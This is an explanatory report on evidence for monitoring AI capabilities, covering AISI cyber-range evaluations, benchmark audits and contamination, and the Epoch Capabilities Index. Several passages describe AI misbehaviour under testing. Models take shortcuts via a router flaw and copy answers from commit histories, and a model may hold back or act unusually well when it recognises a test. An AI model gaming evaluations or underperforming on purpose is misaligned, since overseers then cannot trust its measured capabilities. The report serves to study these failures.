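# Evidence for Monitoring AI Capabilities: Benchmarks, Developer Disclosures and Regulatory Filings

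## What is being monitored, and what counts as evidence?

AI capability monitoring is the ongoing collection of evidence about what AI models can do and how fast that is changing. Governments use it to judge when a new model needs precautions, researchers use it to track progress in the field, and companies use it to decide what they can safely release. A capability is what a model can do under suitable conditions. Capabilities cannot be observed directly, so monitors infer them, mostly from scores on standard tests, technical documents that developers publish about their own models, and reports that developers must file by law.

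A monitor might ask whether a new model can carry out a multi-step attack on a company's computer network from start to finish without human help. The most direct public evidence dates from 1 December 2026 and comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of these OpenAI models broke the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which lost a twelfth run to an infrastructure fault. The models began with network access but no login credentials. Help Net Security's *AI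 models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that, to succeed, they had to recover the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password for the company's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Other public evidence bears on the same question:

- Earlier tests of the same kind. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, covers The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.
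- Tests of single skills. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and it features in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).
- The developer's own assessment. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on cybersecurity.
- Whatever OpenAI has filed with regulators, some of which stays confidential.
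- Incidents. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry.
- Spending figures and data-centre permits. These bear on how many copies of a model a company could run, and hardly at all on whether one copy can break into a network.

### From a score to a risk

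Discussions of such results often fail to distinguish between a test score, a capability, a capability shift and a risk. "12 out of 12" is a score. The claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a defended network unaided is about capability. The claim that models have improved faster than anyone had reason to expect is about a capability shift, and the claim that British companies are in more danger than a year ago is about risk. Each of these three claims needs premises beyond the score.

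A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The harness is the software, prompts, tools and budgets they use to run a model on the benchmark, and elicitation is their effort to get the model's best performance. A score therefore applies to a model in a particular set-up. Anyone who infers a capability from a score has to assume that the harness and elicitation were good enough, that the tasks resemble the work in question, and that the model got its score by solving the tasks as intended.

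AISI states the first of these assumptions explicitly. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. AISI limited every model to 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and used a simple harness, and it acknowledges that both choices understate what the models can do. It reports one result in the form a capability claim should take: with that budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the test. Without the token limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. This is called saturation,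 which means that the best models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them.

Failure is weaker evidence than success. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. AISI warned against concluding that the model lacked skill with such systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office-computing part of the exercise. AISI later reported in its study of time horizons that a newer version of the same model solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Success can also mislead, because the model may have met the questions or answers in its training data (contamination) or cheated by finding a way round the task. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In Zero Energy, a router error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones.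 Those runs are good evidence of what the models can do once they have that access, but they reveal little about whether the models could get in from outside.

A capability shift is a change in what the best models can do that is larger or faster than the earlier trend predicted, or that crosses a level relevant to risk. Establishing the first kind takes a series of comparable measurements and an expectation set beforehand. AISI had both. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks within models' reach was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed at Zero Energy. The router error makes that comparison slightly less reliable,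 because the forecast presumably concerned the network as designed and the models attacked an easier one. A single pass-or-fail exercise also makes steady improvement look like a leap, because a model that gets nine-tenths of the way scores the same as one that gets nowhere.

Risk depends on people and defences as well as on models. To repeat the Zero Energy result in a real break-in, an attacker would need a model that complies, a foothold in the network, and a way to evade anyone monitoring it. AISI tested versions of the models without the public versions' cyber safeguards, on a network with no security team. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise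 any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be better protected than many real ones, in which case the test could understate the risk to them.

Real-world use also introduces factors that no test before release can capture. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue that risks come from real use, and that combining a model with other tools can extend its abilities unpredictably. They want governments to link records of how people use AI to records of incidents, much as the US drug regulator monitors medicines after approval.

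*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the developers' trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes three ways to infer risk from capability. An assessor can compare a new model with an older one already judged safe, or test for a bottleneck, the skill whose absence now stops would-be attackers. The most demanding way is to simulate a large part of the attack with and without the model and measure uplift, which is how much access to the model improves a person's performance of a task. Zero Energy comes close to such a simulation, but AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

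A safety framework is a policy that a developer publishes in advance, setting out which capabilities require which safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous capability at which such a framework, or a law, requires further action. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's determination that both models in that release meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. That determination means the models are capable enough to require further action, but it does not measure how much danger to the public remains once safeguards are in place.

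### Judging a source

Evidence on all these points comes from three main kinds of source: benchmark results, developers' technical documents and regulatory filings. Benchmark results are the most plentiful. The technical documents include system cards (or model cards), in which developers report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. The card for GPT-6.2, for example, covers training data, use inside the company, dangerous capabilities and threat modelling, among other things. Filings are the reports that AI laws require. Outside evaluations, financial and physical records, and incidents support these three. Six criteria apply to all of these sources.

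Independence is how separate the producer of the evidence is from those who gain from it. First-party results come from the model's developer and third-party results from someone else. AISI has no stake in OpenAI's sales, though it could hardly have tested models without safeguards unless OpenAI cooperated. Validity is how well a source's measurements support the claim based on them. Zero Energy ran entirely on a company's own machines, whereas most organisations now use cloud services for logging in, so the result applies to them imperfectly.

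Completeness depends on what the source leaves out, which can include unflattering results, untested skills or whole models. Internal deployment (a developer's use of a model within the company, often before or without public release) is easy to miss because sources may omit it. Stein and colleagues point out that governments that depend on companies' goodwill may hear most from the companies most willing to talk. Timeliness is how soon the evidence appears after the fact it describes. AISI published its Zero Energy result two weeks after the system card for GPT-6.2 and about three months after OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

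Checkability is whether an outsider can repeat the work or trace the figure. Press coverage of Zero Energy shows why tracing matters. The Jakarta Post reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, but Engadget made clear that this was the fastest run. The median was about three times as long. Mathur called the network "weakly defended", which is how AISI had described the easier exercise in April. The last criterion is the penalty for a false statement. A company that misleads its investors or a regulator may face fines or lawsuits, while a researcher who publishes a wrong score loses some standing. Penalties deter lies better than vagueness, because a carefully worded statement can be true but contain almost no information.

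The table gives the usual case for each family. Individual documents can do better or worse.

| Source | Independence | Validity for capability | Completeness | Timeliness | Checkability | Penalty for falsehood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark results | Mixed; developers and outsiders both run them | Good for the tasks tested, weaker beyond | Only the models and tasks someone chose | Days or weeks after release | High if tasks and harness are public | Mostly reputation |
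| Developers' technical documents | Low | Potentially high, given full access | Largely the developer's choice | Usually at release | Low | Reputation, some legal liability |
| Legally required filings | Low; the developer writes them | Depends on what the law asks | Minimum contents fixed by law | Set by deadlines | Low for the public, higher for regulators | Fines under some laws |
| Outside evaluations | Higher, but often reliant on access | High if the tests are realistic | Limited by access and time | Before release to months after | Medium | Reputation |
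| Financial and physical records | Mixed | Low; they track inputs | Patchy outside listed companies and permitted sites | Often quarterly or slower | High | Strong for securities filings |
| Incidents | Varies with the reporter | High for what happened, low for what did not | Low; many go unnoticed | After the event | Varies | Varies |

The families of evidence overlap. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra contains sections on evaluations by AISI and by Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, so the public can read third-party findings in a first-party document.

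### Why governments monitor, and who does it

Much of the case for making AI monitoring a public function goes back to *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021). Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark at Anthropic. They observed that AI products such as facial recognition and deepfakes kept catching governments unprepared. Governments already used inflation figures to steer the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but for AI they relied on occasionally convening experts, which was slow. Meanwhile, the field was constantly producing usable data in benchmark scores, research papers and published figures on computing use. Whittlestone and Clark therefore argued that governments should build a standing capacity to collect and interpret this data.

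They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating the measurement over time to detect changes. A single measurement can support a claim about capability, but showing that capabilities have shifted requires monitoring. They wanted much of the work done inside government, so that it would answer policymakers' questions and train public servants who understood the technology. They feared that without active government involvement, industry would capture the standards and "mark their own work". They also recognized that the plan could fail if the measurement office produced figures that no decision-maker used.

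Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would exploit the gap to deploy harmful products, officials would fall further behind and legislate in haste, and private funders would pay for measurement that suited commercial interests. These predictions are hard to assess because governments did part of what Whittlestone and Clark asked for. Monitoring has not prevented every surprise. AISI had followed cyber capabilities since 2023 and still misjudged how long Zero Energy would last, though it learned this from its own test, which is better than learning it from an attack.

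Testers now get access well beyond what Whittlestone and Clark proposed. They imagined officials testing what any customer could buy, and expressly did not ask for privileged access to companies' internal technology, though they allowed for confidential sharing on security threats. The Zero Energy result came from versions of the models that were not sold to ordinary customers.

Three public bodies matter most here in 2026. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The UK's AISI, set up in 2023, evaluates the capabilities and risks of the most advanced models, often before launch. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models and develops methods for measuring them. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI jointly examined Kimi K3,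 a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and AISI reported that it trails the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

Epoch AI, a research organisation outside government, runs and compiles benchmarks and tracks the computing power, data centres and money behind AI. METR, a research non-profit, tests how well models work on their own and estimates their time horizons on software tasks.

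## When does a benchmark score misstate what a model can do?

A benchmark score can overstate or understate what a model can do, and a single benchmark can do both at once. Scores are too high when the answers were in the model's training data, when the grading accepts wrong answers, when the model finds a shortcut, or when its developer trained it specifically for that test. They are too low when testers fail to elicit the model's full ability, when the grading rejects correct answers, or when the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. In 2026 OpenAI and Epoch AI audited three prominent benchmarks and found many faulty tasks in each.

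### Three audits

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from the history of real software projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests that determine whether it has succeeded. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a proper fix, while others check that nothing else has broken. The project's programmers wrote the tests for their own fix, so a different fix that works equally well may fail them.

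OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests for one task require a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. OpenAI found tests that require one particular implementation in 35.5% of the tasks it audited. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one task from the mathematics package SymPy describes a single fault, but its tests cover three. With other problems included, 59.4% of the audited tasks had flaws.

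That percentage covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which o3, an older model of its own, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty tasks are likely to be concentrated in this group. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. Since o3 reliably solved the 362 unaudited tasks, their tests probably do not reject correct answers, but they could still accept wrong ones.

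OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and past attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents supervised by a researcher examined only the flagged tasks and found 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). Human engineers, five per task, reviewed the same 286 and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two results and assumes that the filter missed few broken tasks among the 445 it did not flag.

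A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes a separate audit of the entire set, which found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. The two audits agree more closely than a comparison of their headline figures would indicate, because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests let incomplete solutions pass. Without those tasks, OpenAI's figures fall to about 23% and 25%.

FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of original mathematics problems, runs from undergraduate level in its lowest tier to research level in Tier 4. The model submits its answer as a short Python function, which allows automatic grading. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a human review would follow. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a higher final count of 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or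 42% of the original 350. Epoch reviewed every tier, so this figure describes the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. It may still be too low, since it leaves out any errors that both the AI and the human reviewers missed.

### What a perfect model would score

Tasks that reject correct answers limit how high an honest score can go. If 15 of a test's 100 tasks reject correct answers, a model that solves all 100 will get credit for only 85.

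If a model scores 92, it must have passed at least 7 of the 15 faulty tasks. It may have guessed details that the tests required but the descriptions left out, learned them from official solutions in its training data, or exploited a flaw in the grader. In these cases the extra points are poor evidence of skill, and such a score is a reason to check for contamination. The auditors may also have been too harsh, in which case some of the 15 tasks were passable and the ceiling should be higher than 85. A score at or below the ceiling does not rule out contamination, because a model could pass ten faulty tasks from memory, fail ten sound ones and still get 85.

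Lenient grading distorts scores in the opposite direction, by passing wrong answers. Suppose that 5 of the remaining 85 tasks accept anything the model submits. A model that can do a fraction p of the tasks will then score 5 + 80p on average. A model that can do nothing gets 5, one that can do half the tasks gets 45, and a perfect one gets 85. The score overstates the ability of any model that can do less than a quarter of the tasks and understates the ability of any model that can do more. The gap between any two models' scores is also a fifth smaller than the true gap.

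SWE-bench Verified resembles the first version of this example. If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible to pass, the ceiling would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, which put it within three points of that ceiling. The slowdown in scores was therefore weak evidence that the models had stopped improving. OpenAI also found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One of these came from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and its tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the task description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

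On SWE-bench Pro, the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If a quarter of the tasks reject correct answers, no model should legitimately score above about 75%. Some of those tasks may be unfair rather than impossible, and a model could pass them with a good guess. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports copying as another cause of high scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs in which programmers record every change.

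### Memorised answers, shortcuts and training for the test

To look for contamination in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview on every task. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task and could change its approach between turns. Because GPT-5 had access to the official solution, another model checked the most serious cases to see whether its prompts had revealed too much. All three models reproduced the official fix, or exact wording from the task description, for at least some tasks. Gemini did so when given only the task's ID number. The experiment shows that the models had been trained on some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores.

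Epoch has a more direct check for FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions, while Epoch withholds the other 20. If access had helped OpenAI's models, they should do better on the 28. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five of them withheld. That is 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of those OpenAI had. Eight is too few for a firm conclusion, and the withheld problems may be easier, but the result does not suggest that OpenAI's access inflated the score.

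In a shortcut, unlike in contamination, the model obtains the answer during the test, for example by reading a commit history. Shortcuts are easier to catch than contamination because the record of the run shows what the model did, but they are hard to prevent when a model can search the web. Epoch AI notes that the model may come across the original dataset or a site that has copied part of a problem, so testers have to keep updating a list of banned sites.

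Sometimes the grader makes a mistake. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) examined four families of tests in which models use software tools to carry out requests, such as changing a customer's order. Three experts reviewed the complete records of 496 tasks, and their verdict differed from the benchmark's on 92 of them, or 18.5%. Some grading programs rejected valid solutions that left a database in a slightly different state from the expected one, while some AI graders gave credit for work the model had never done. On one benchmark, 23 evaluations of the same set-up gave scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. Vaghasiya and colleagues have some interest in finding fault with these benchmarks because they offer their own as an improvement, but they have released their records for others to check.

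Training aimed at the test is harder to detect than any of these. A developer can train a model on thousands of tasks that resemble a benchmark's without using any of its actual questions. The model does get better at such tasks, so the score is accurate for them, but it becomes a worse guide to how well the model does related work. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about MATH Level 5, a set of mathematics problems, because developers have trained many models on mathematical material that may overlap with it. Testers can check for this by giving the model new tasks that need the same skill in a different format. A sharp drop in its score would suggest that the training was too narrow.

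### Scores that are too low

Some models have scored worse than chance. GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions with four possible answers each, so random guessing should get 25%. Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, averaged 15% in Epoch AI's tests because it often failed to give its answer in the required format and got no credit for those questions.

This is a simple case of weak elicitation, and the causes are often just as mundane with newer models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* logs such problems. In July 2025, network faults and timeouts interrupted xAI's Grok 4 on 8 of the 48 problems. Epoch generally had to count those as wrong, and Grok 4 scored 2%. In November 2025, Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens per problem after noticing that they increasingly ran out. In January 2026, it found a fault in its grader for one problem and gave credit to GPT-5 Pro and four versions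 of GPT-5.2, all of which had solved it.

How a tester connects to a model can affect its score as much as the test does. Epoch AI found that one cloud service did not receive the setting that controls how long a model reasons, so the model performed the same at all three levels. The Chinese developer MiniMax says that its model gains 23 percentage points on a test of customer-service tasks when testers use the company's own interface instead of the standard one. Epoch also found that outside companies serve recently released models less reliably than established models, yet evaluators want to test new models as early as possible. A disappointing score in the week of a release is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

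A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. If it holds back on a test of a dangerous skill, its score will be too low, and more tokens or better software may not raise it, because the model already had what it needed. If it behaves unusually well in a test of its conduct, the result will be too reassuring. Testers cannot tell from the score or the pass rate that this has happened. They can compare the model's behaviour in an obvious test with its behaviour in a more realistic setting, but the model may recognise that setting as a test too.

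### Do the tasks represent the capability?

Even a benchmark with perfect grading can mislead if it measures something other than what its name suggests. Construct validity is the degree to which the tasks represent the capability that the benchmark claims to measure. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in how researchers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored the results. Their recommendations include defining the capability first and then choosing tasks that represent all of it. For instance, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on its questions is weak evidence of how well the model handles awkward numbers.

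SWE-bench Verified has the same limitation. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. A high score, if contamination did not produce it, is good evidence that a model can repair specific faults in well-known Python code. It is much weaker evidence about software engineering in general, which includes deciding what to build and working on private code the model has never seen.

Benchmarks for making programs run faster have a more basic problem, because their official solutions are supposed to produce a measurable speedup and many don't do so reliably. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the official solutions from three of these benchmarks repeatedly on four types of cloud computer. On SWE-Perf, only 11 of 140 solutions met the benchmark's own standard in every run, and the median change in running time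 was 0.03%. A model's score on SWE-Perf may therefore depend more on random variation between runs than on skill. Solutions met the standard more often on the other two benchmarks, with 39 of 102 passing in every run on GSO and 411 of 498 on SWE-fficiency.

Developers add to the confusion by presenting results inconsistently. A preprint summarised in the *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) examined 231 benchmarks across 139 model releases from 11 developers in 2025. It found that 63.2% of the benchmarks highlighted in the releases were used by only one developer, and that the same test was sometimes presented as evidence of different skills in different releases.

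Experts on a benchmark can also read too much into its scores. When OpenAI announced that o3 had reached 25% on FrontierMath, Elliot Glazer, the benchmark's main developer, expected the model to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, by an employee of the European AI Office writing in a personal capacity, recounts this and concludes that Glazer and the writer had both overreacted. By then the public could use a smaller model, o3-mini, which scored 20% on the same benchmark. Later models are far stronger, so the episode doesn't show what AI can do in mathematics now.

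### How a benchmark wears out

Models solved almost none of Tier 4 when Epoch introduced it in mid-2025. After the runs with GPT-5 Pro, all models combined had solved nine of the 48 private problems. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10% in early 2026. In June 2026 the company's Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on the corrected version, which has 41 private problems. Fable 5 had failed only about five of them, so a later model could beat it by no more than that, however much better it was at mathematics.

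Some of that rise came from the corrections. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article that draws partly on a secondary leaderboard, puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of the difference to the corrected problems. The old score corresponds to 17 solved problems and the new one to 29 or 30, a gain of 12 or 13. Epoch corrected 12 problems in Tier 4, so the corrections could explain nearly all of the gain only if GPT-5.5 failed all 12 before and solved all 12 afterwards. Different settings, or luck, probably contributed too.

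Saturation is a particular problem for risk assessment. As *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) points out, developers used to be able to cite a low score on a hard test as evidence that a model was not yet capable enough to be dangerous. They can't do this when a model solves nearly everything on the test. Epoch AI's Greg Burnham argues in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) that the usual kind of reasoning test is obsolete. Such a test uses only text, is easy to grade, takes an expert several hours, and contains tasks that experts still do better than AI. He says that new benchmarks will have to give up at least one of these features. Each choice has a drawback. Tasks that are hard to grade need human judges, for example, and longer tasks cost more to run.

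### Are benchmarks useless, then?

Benchmark scores can be informative despite these flaws. Burnham and his colleague Tom Adamczewski argue against pessimism about benchmarks in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, and the FrontierMath revision gives them some support. Digital Applied reports that all scores rose after the corrections, but the models stayed in roughly the same order. The old version badly understated how many problems the models could solve but still ranked them fairly well.

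New kinds of task also avoid several of the errors. Private tasks are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. Unsolved problems are safer still, because they have no known answer to leak. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a benchmark based on questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It contains 68 problems, all open in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Epoch uses versions written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, so a persuasive but faulty argument should not pass.

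Expert graders can accept a correct answer in an unexpected form that a fixed set of tests may reject. The organisers of First Proof, a set of unpublished problems from mathematicians' own research, brought graders together at Harvard for two days. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, the graders accepted proofs whose flaws were minor and easy to repair. Some answers were borderline, so the final scores depended partly on the graders' judgement.

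None of these measures removes every error. FrontierMath's problems came from expert mathematicians and were mostly private, but 42% of them still needed correcting or removing. Earlier human checks had suggested that only about one in twenty needed correction, according to Digital Applied. Privacy also makes such mistakes harder for outsiders to find, and it offers less protection when a developer has some of the answers, as OpenAI does with FrontierMath. An unsolved problem stays free of contamination only until someone publishes a solution. A computer can confirm that a proof in Lean is valid, but the benchmark's creators still have to check that the Lean version states the original problem correctly.

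Weak elicitation, test recognition and poor construct validity can affect any of these benchmarks. For instance, FrontierMath Erdős gives every model a fixed budget, which makes the results easier to compare but may stop a model before it reaches a proof it could have found. A model that does well on Erdős's problems may also be much less useful for helping a mathematician decide which problem to work on.

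## Can benchmark trends show that capabilities have shifted?

Benchmark trends can reveal a capability shift if the measurements stay comparable for long enough and the change is large. Public results provide clear evidence of one acceleration, in 2024, mostly on mathematics and programming tests. The evidence for another in 2026 is strong in cybersecurity but much less certain elsewhere.

A single benchmark score rarely shows that capabilities have shifted, partly because testers get different scores from the same model. In October 2024, Anthropic claimed that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus three points. It attributes the gap to different settings. Epoch AI also finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which leaves little time to establish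 a trend and then notice a departure from it.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI deals with this by combining many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has one number for its ability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the score that a model should get on a benchmark as:

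expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model with an ability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of ability on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar ability, but it stops being informative sooner as models improve.

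Epoch estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the known scores. Models with scores on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so Epoch can compare models that share no benchmark. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, each with at least four scores. Epoch uses a model's best score across different settings and adjusts for lucky guesses and known error rates in the questions. For 14 of the benchmarks, mostly older ones, it relies on scores that developers reported.

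A single number can misrepresent a model's capabilities. Epoch AI warns that the index may give a highly specialised model a low value even if it is very good in its own field, and may overrate models whose developers trained them for popular tests. The values are also meaningful only in comparison, as gaps between models or as the rate at which the best value rises.

### A worked example

Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, scored 162.5 on the index. GPT-6 Astra, released 86 days later, scored 167, according to Epoch's September entry. On a trend of 15 points a year, the best score should have risen by 15 × 86/365, or about 3.5 points. It rose by 4.5 points. That one-point difference is enough to raise the annual rate to 19 points, which looks like a marked acceleration.

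Revisions to the index can be that large. Epoch AI re-estimates every value when new results come in, so a model's value can change even if nobody has retested it. In Epoch AI's analysis of data up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 and GPT-5.2 had 152.0. In its September 2026 table, they have 153.1 and 153.3, which reverses their order. GPT-5.5 Pro may have moved further. Tech Jack Solutions' *Four Models, Three Points Apart* gave it 159 in spring 2026, and the September table has 161.7. Fable 5's value is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8.

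A forecast that allows for this uncertainty is a better comparison for Astra. Epoch fitted a trend to data from 1 September, two days before Astra's release, and found growth of 14 points a year since September 2024. Extended to 3 September, the trend gives 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra's score is well inside this interval, so it is consistent with no change in the rate of progress. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* correctly calls the score a record, but a rising trend produces records regularly.

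GPT-6.2 Astra's score is also weak evidence that the rate has stayed the same. Astra would have had to gain more than 8.3 points in 86 days, a pace of 35 points a year, to land above the interval. If the rate had doubled on the day Fable 5 came out, the best score would not have crossed the upper limit until about mid-November. The limit was around 174 by then, so Astra would need at least that score to stand out from the trend. The index can detect a large acceleration within months, but a moderate one could take far longer to show.

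### The acceleration of 2024

With several years of data, Epoch AI found a break in the trend. It took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record. It then fitted two straight lines that met at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 possible dates for it. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

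Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch had to check that the improvement justified the extra complexity. It used two standard measures that penalise additional parameters, where lower values are better. The Akaike criterion fell from 48.8 for one line to 43.6 for two, and the stricter Bayesian criterion fell from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch also resampled the data at random 2,000 times. Two lines scored better on the Akaike criterion in 90% of these samples and on the Bayesian criterion in about 80%. This is good evidence for a break, though it is based on a modest amount of data. The size of the speed-up is much less certain, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times.

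This analysis did not test whether growth had been speeding up smoothly all along. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve, including smooth ones, on four measures of capability. For each measure, Epoch fitted the curves to the data up to a given date and checked how well they predicted the next six months, a test that curves that only fit the past well tend to fail. Epoch then repeated this, adding one observation each time.

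Three of the four measures showed an acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Two separate lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smooth curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In that test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions developers have not been training them for. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so Epoch could have missed a change.

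The evidence for a break is stronger than the evidence for its date, and "April 2024" is probably best read as "some time in 2024". The 90% interval for the break in the two-line analysis ends on 19 August 2024, before OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September. The method may explain this. On the day of the release, Epoch's later trend for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above its trend for other models. Two lines that have to meet cannot reproduce a sudden jump, so the best fit starts climbing before the jump happens.

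Any such finding also depends on the scale. Stretching part of the vertical axis can remove a bend in a line, and the ECI's axis comes from the assumption that scores follow the formula above. On METR's scale, Epoch found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, and dated it to October 2024.

### Measuring progress in human working time

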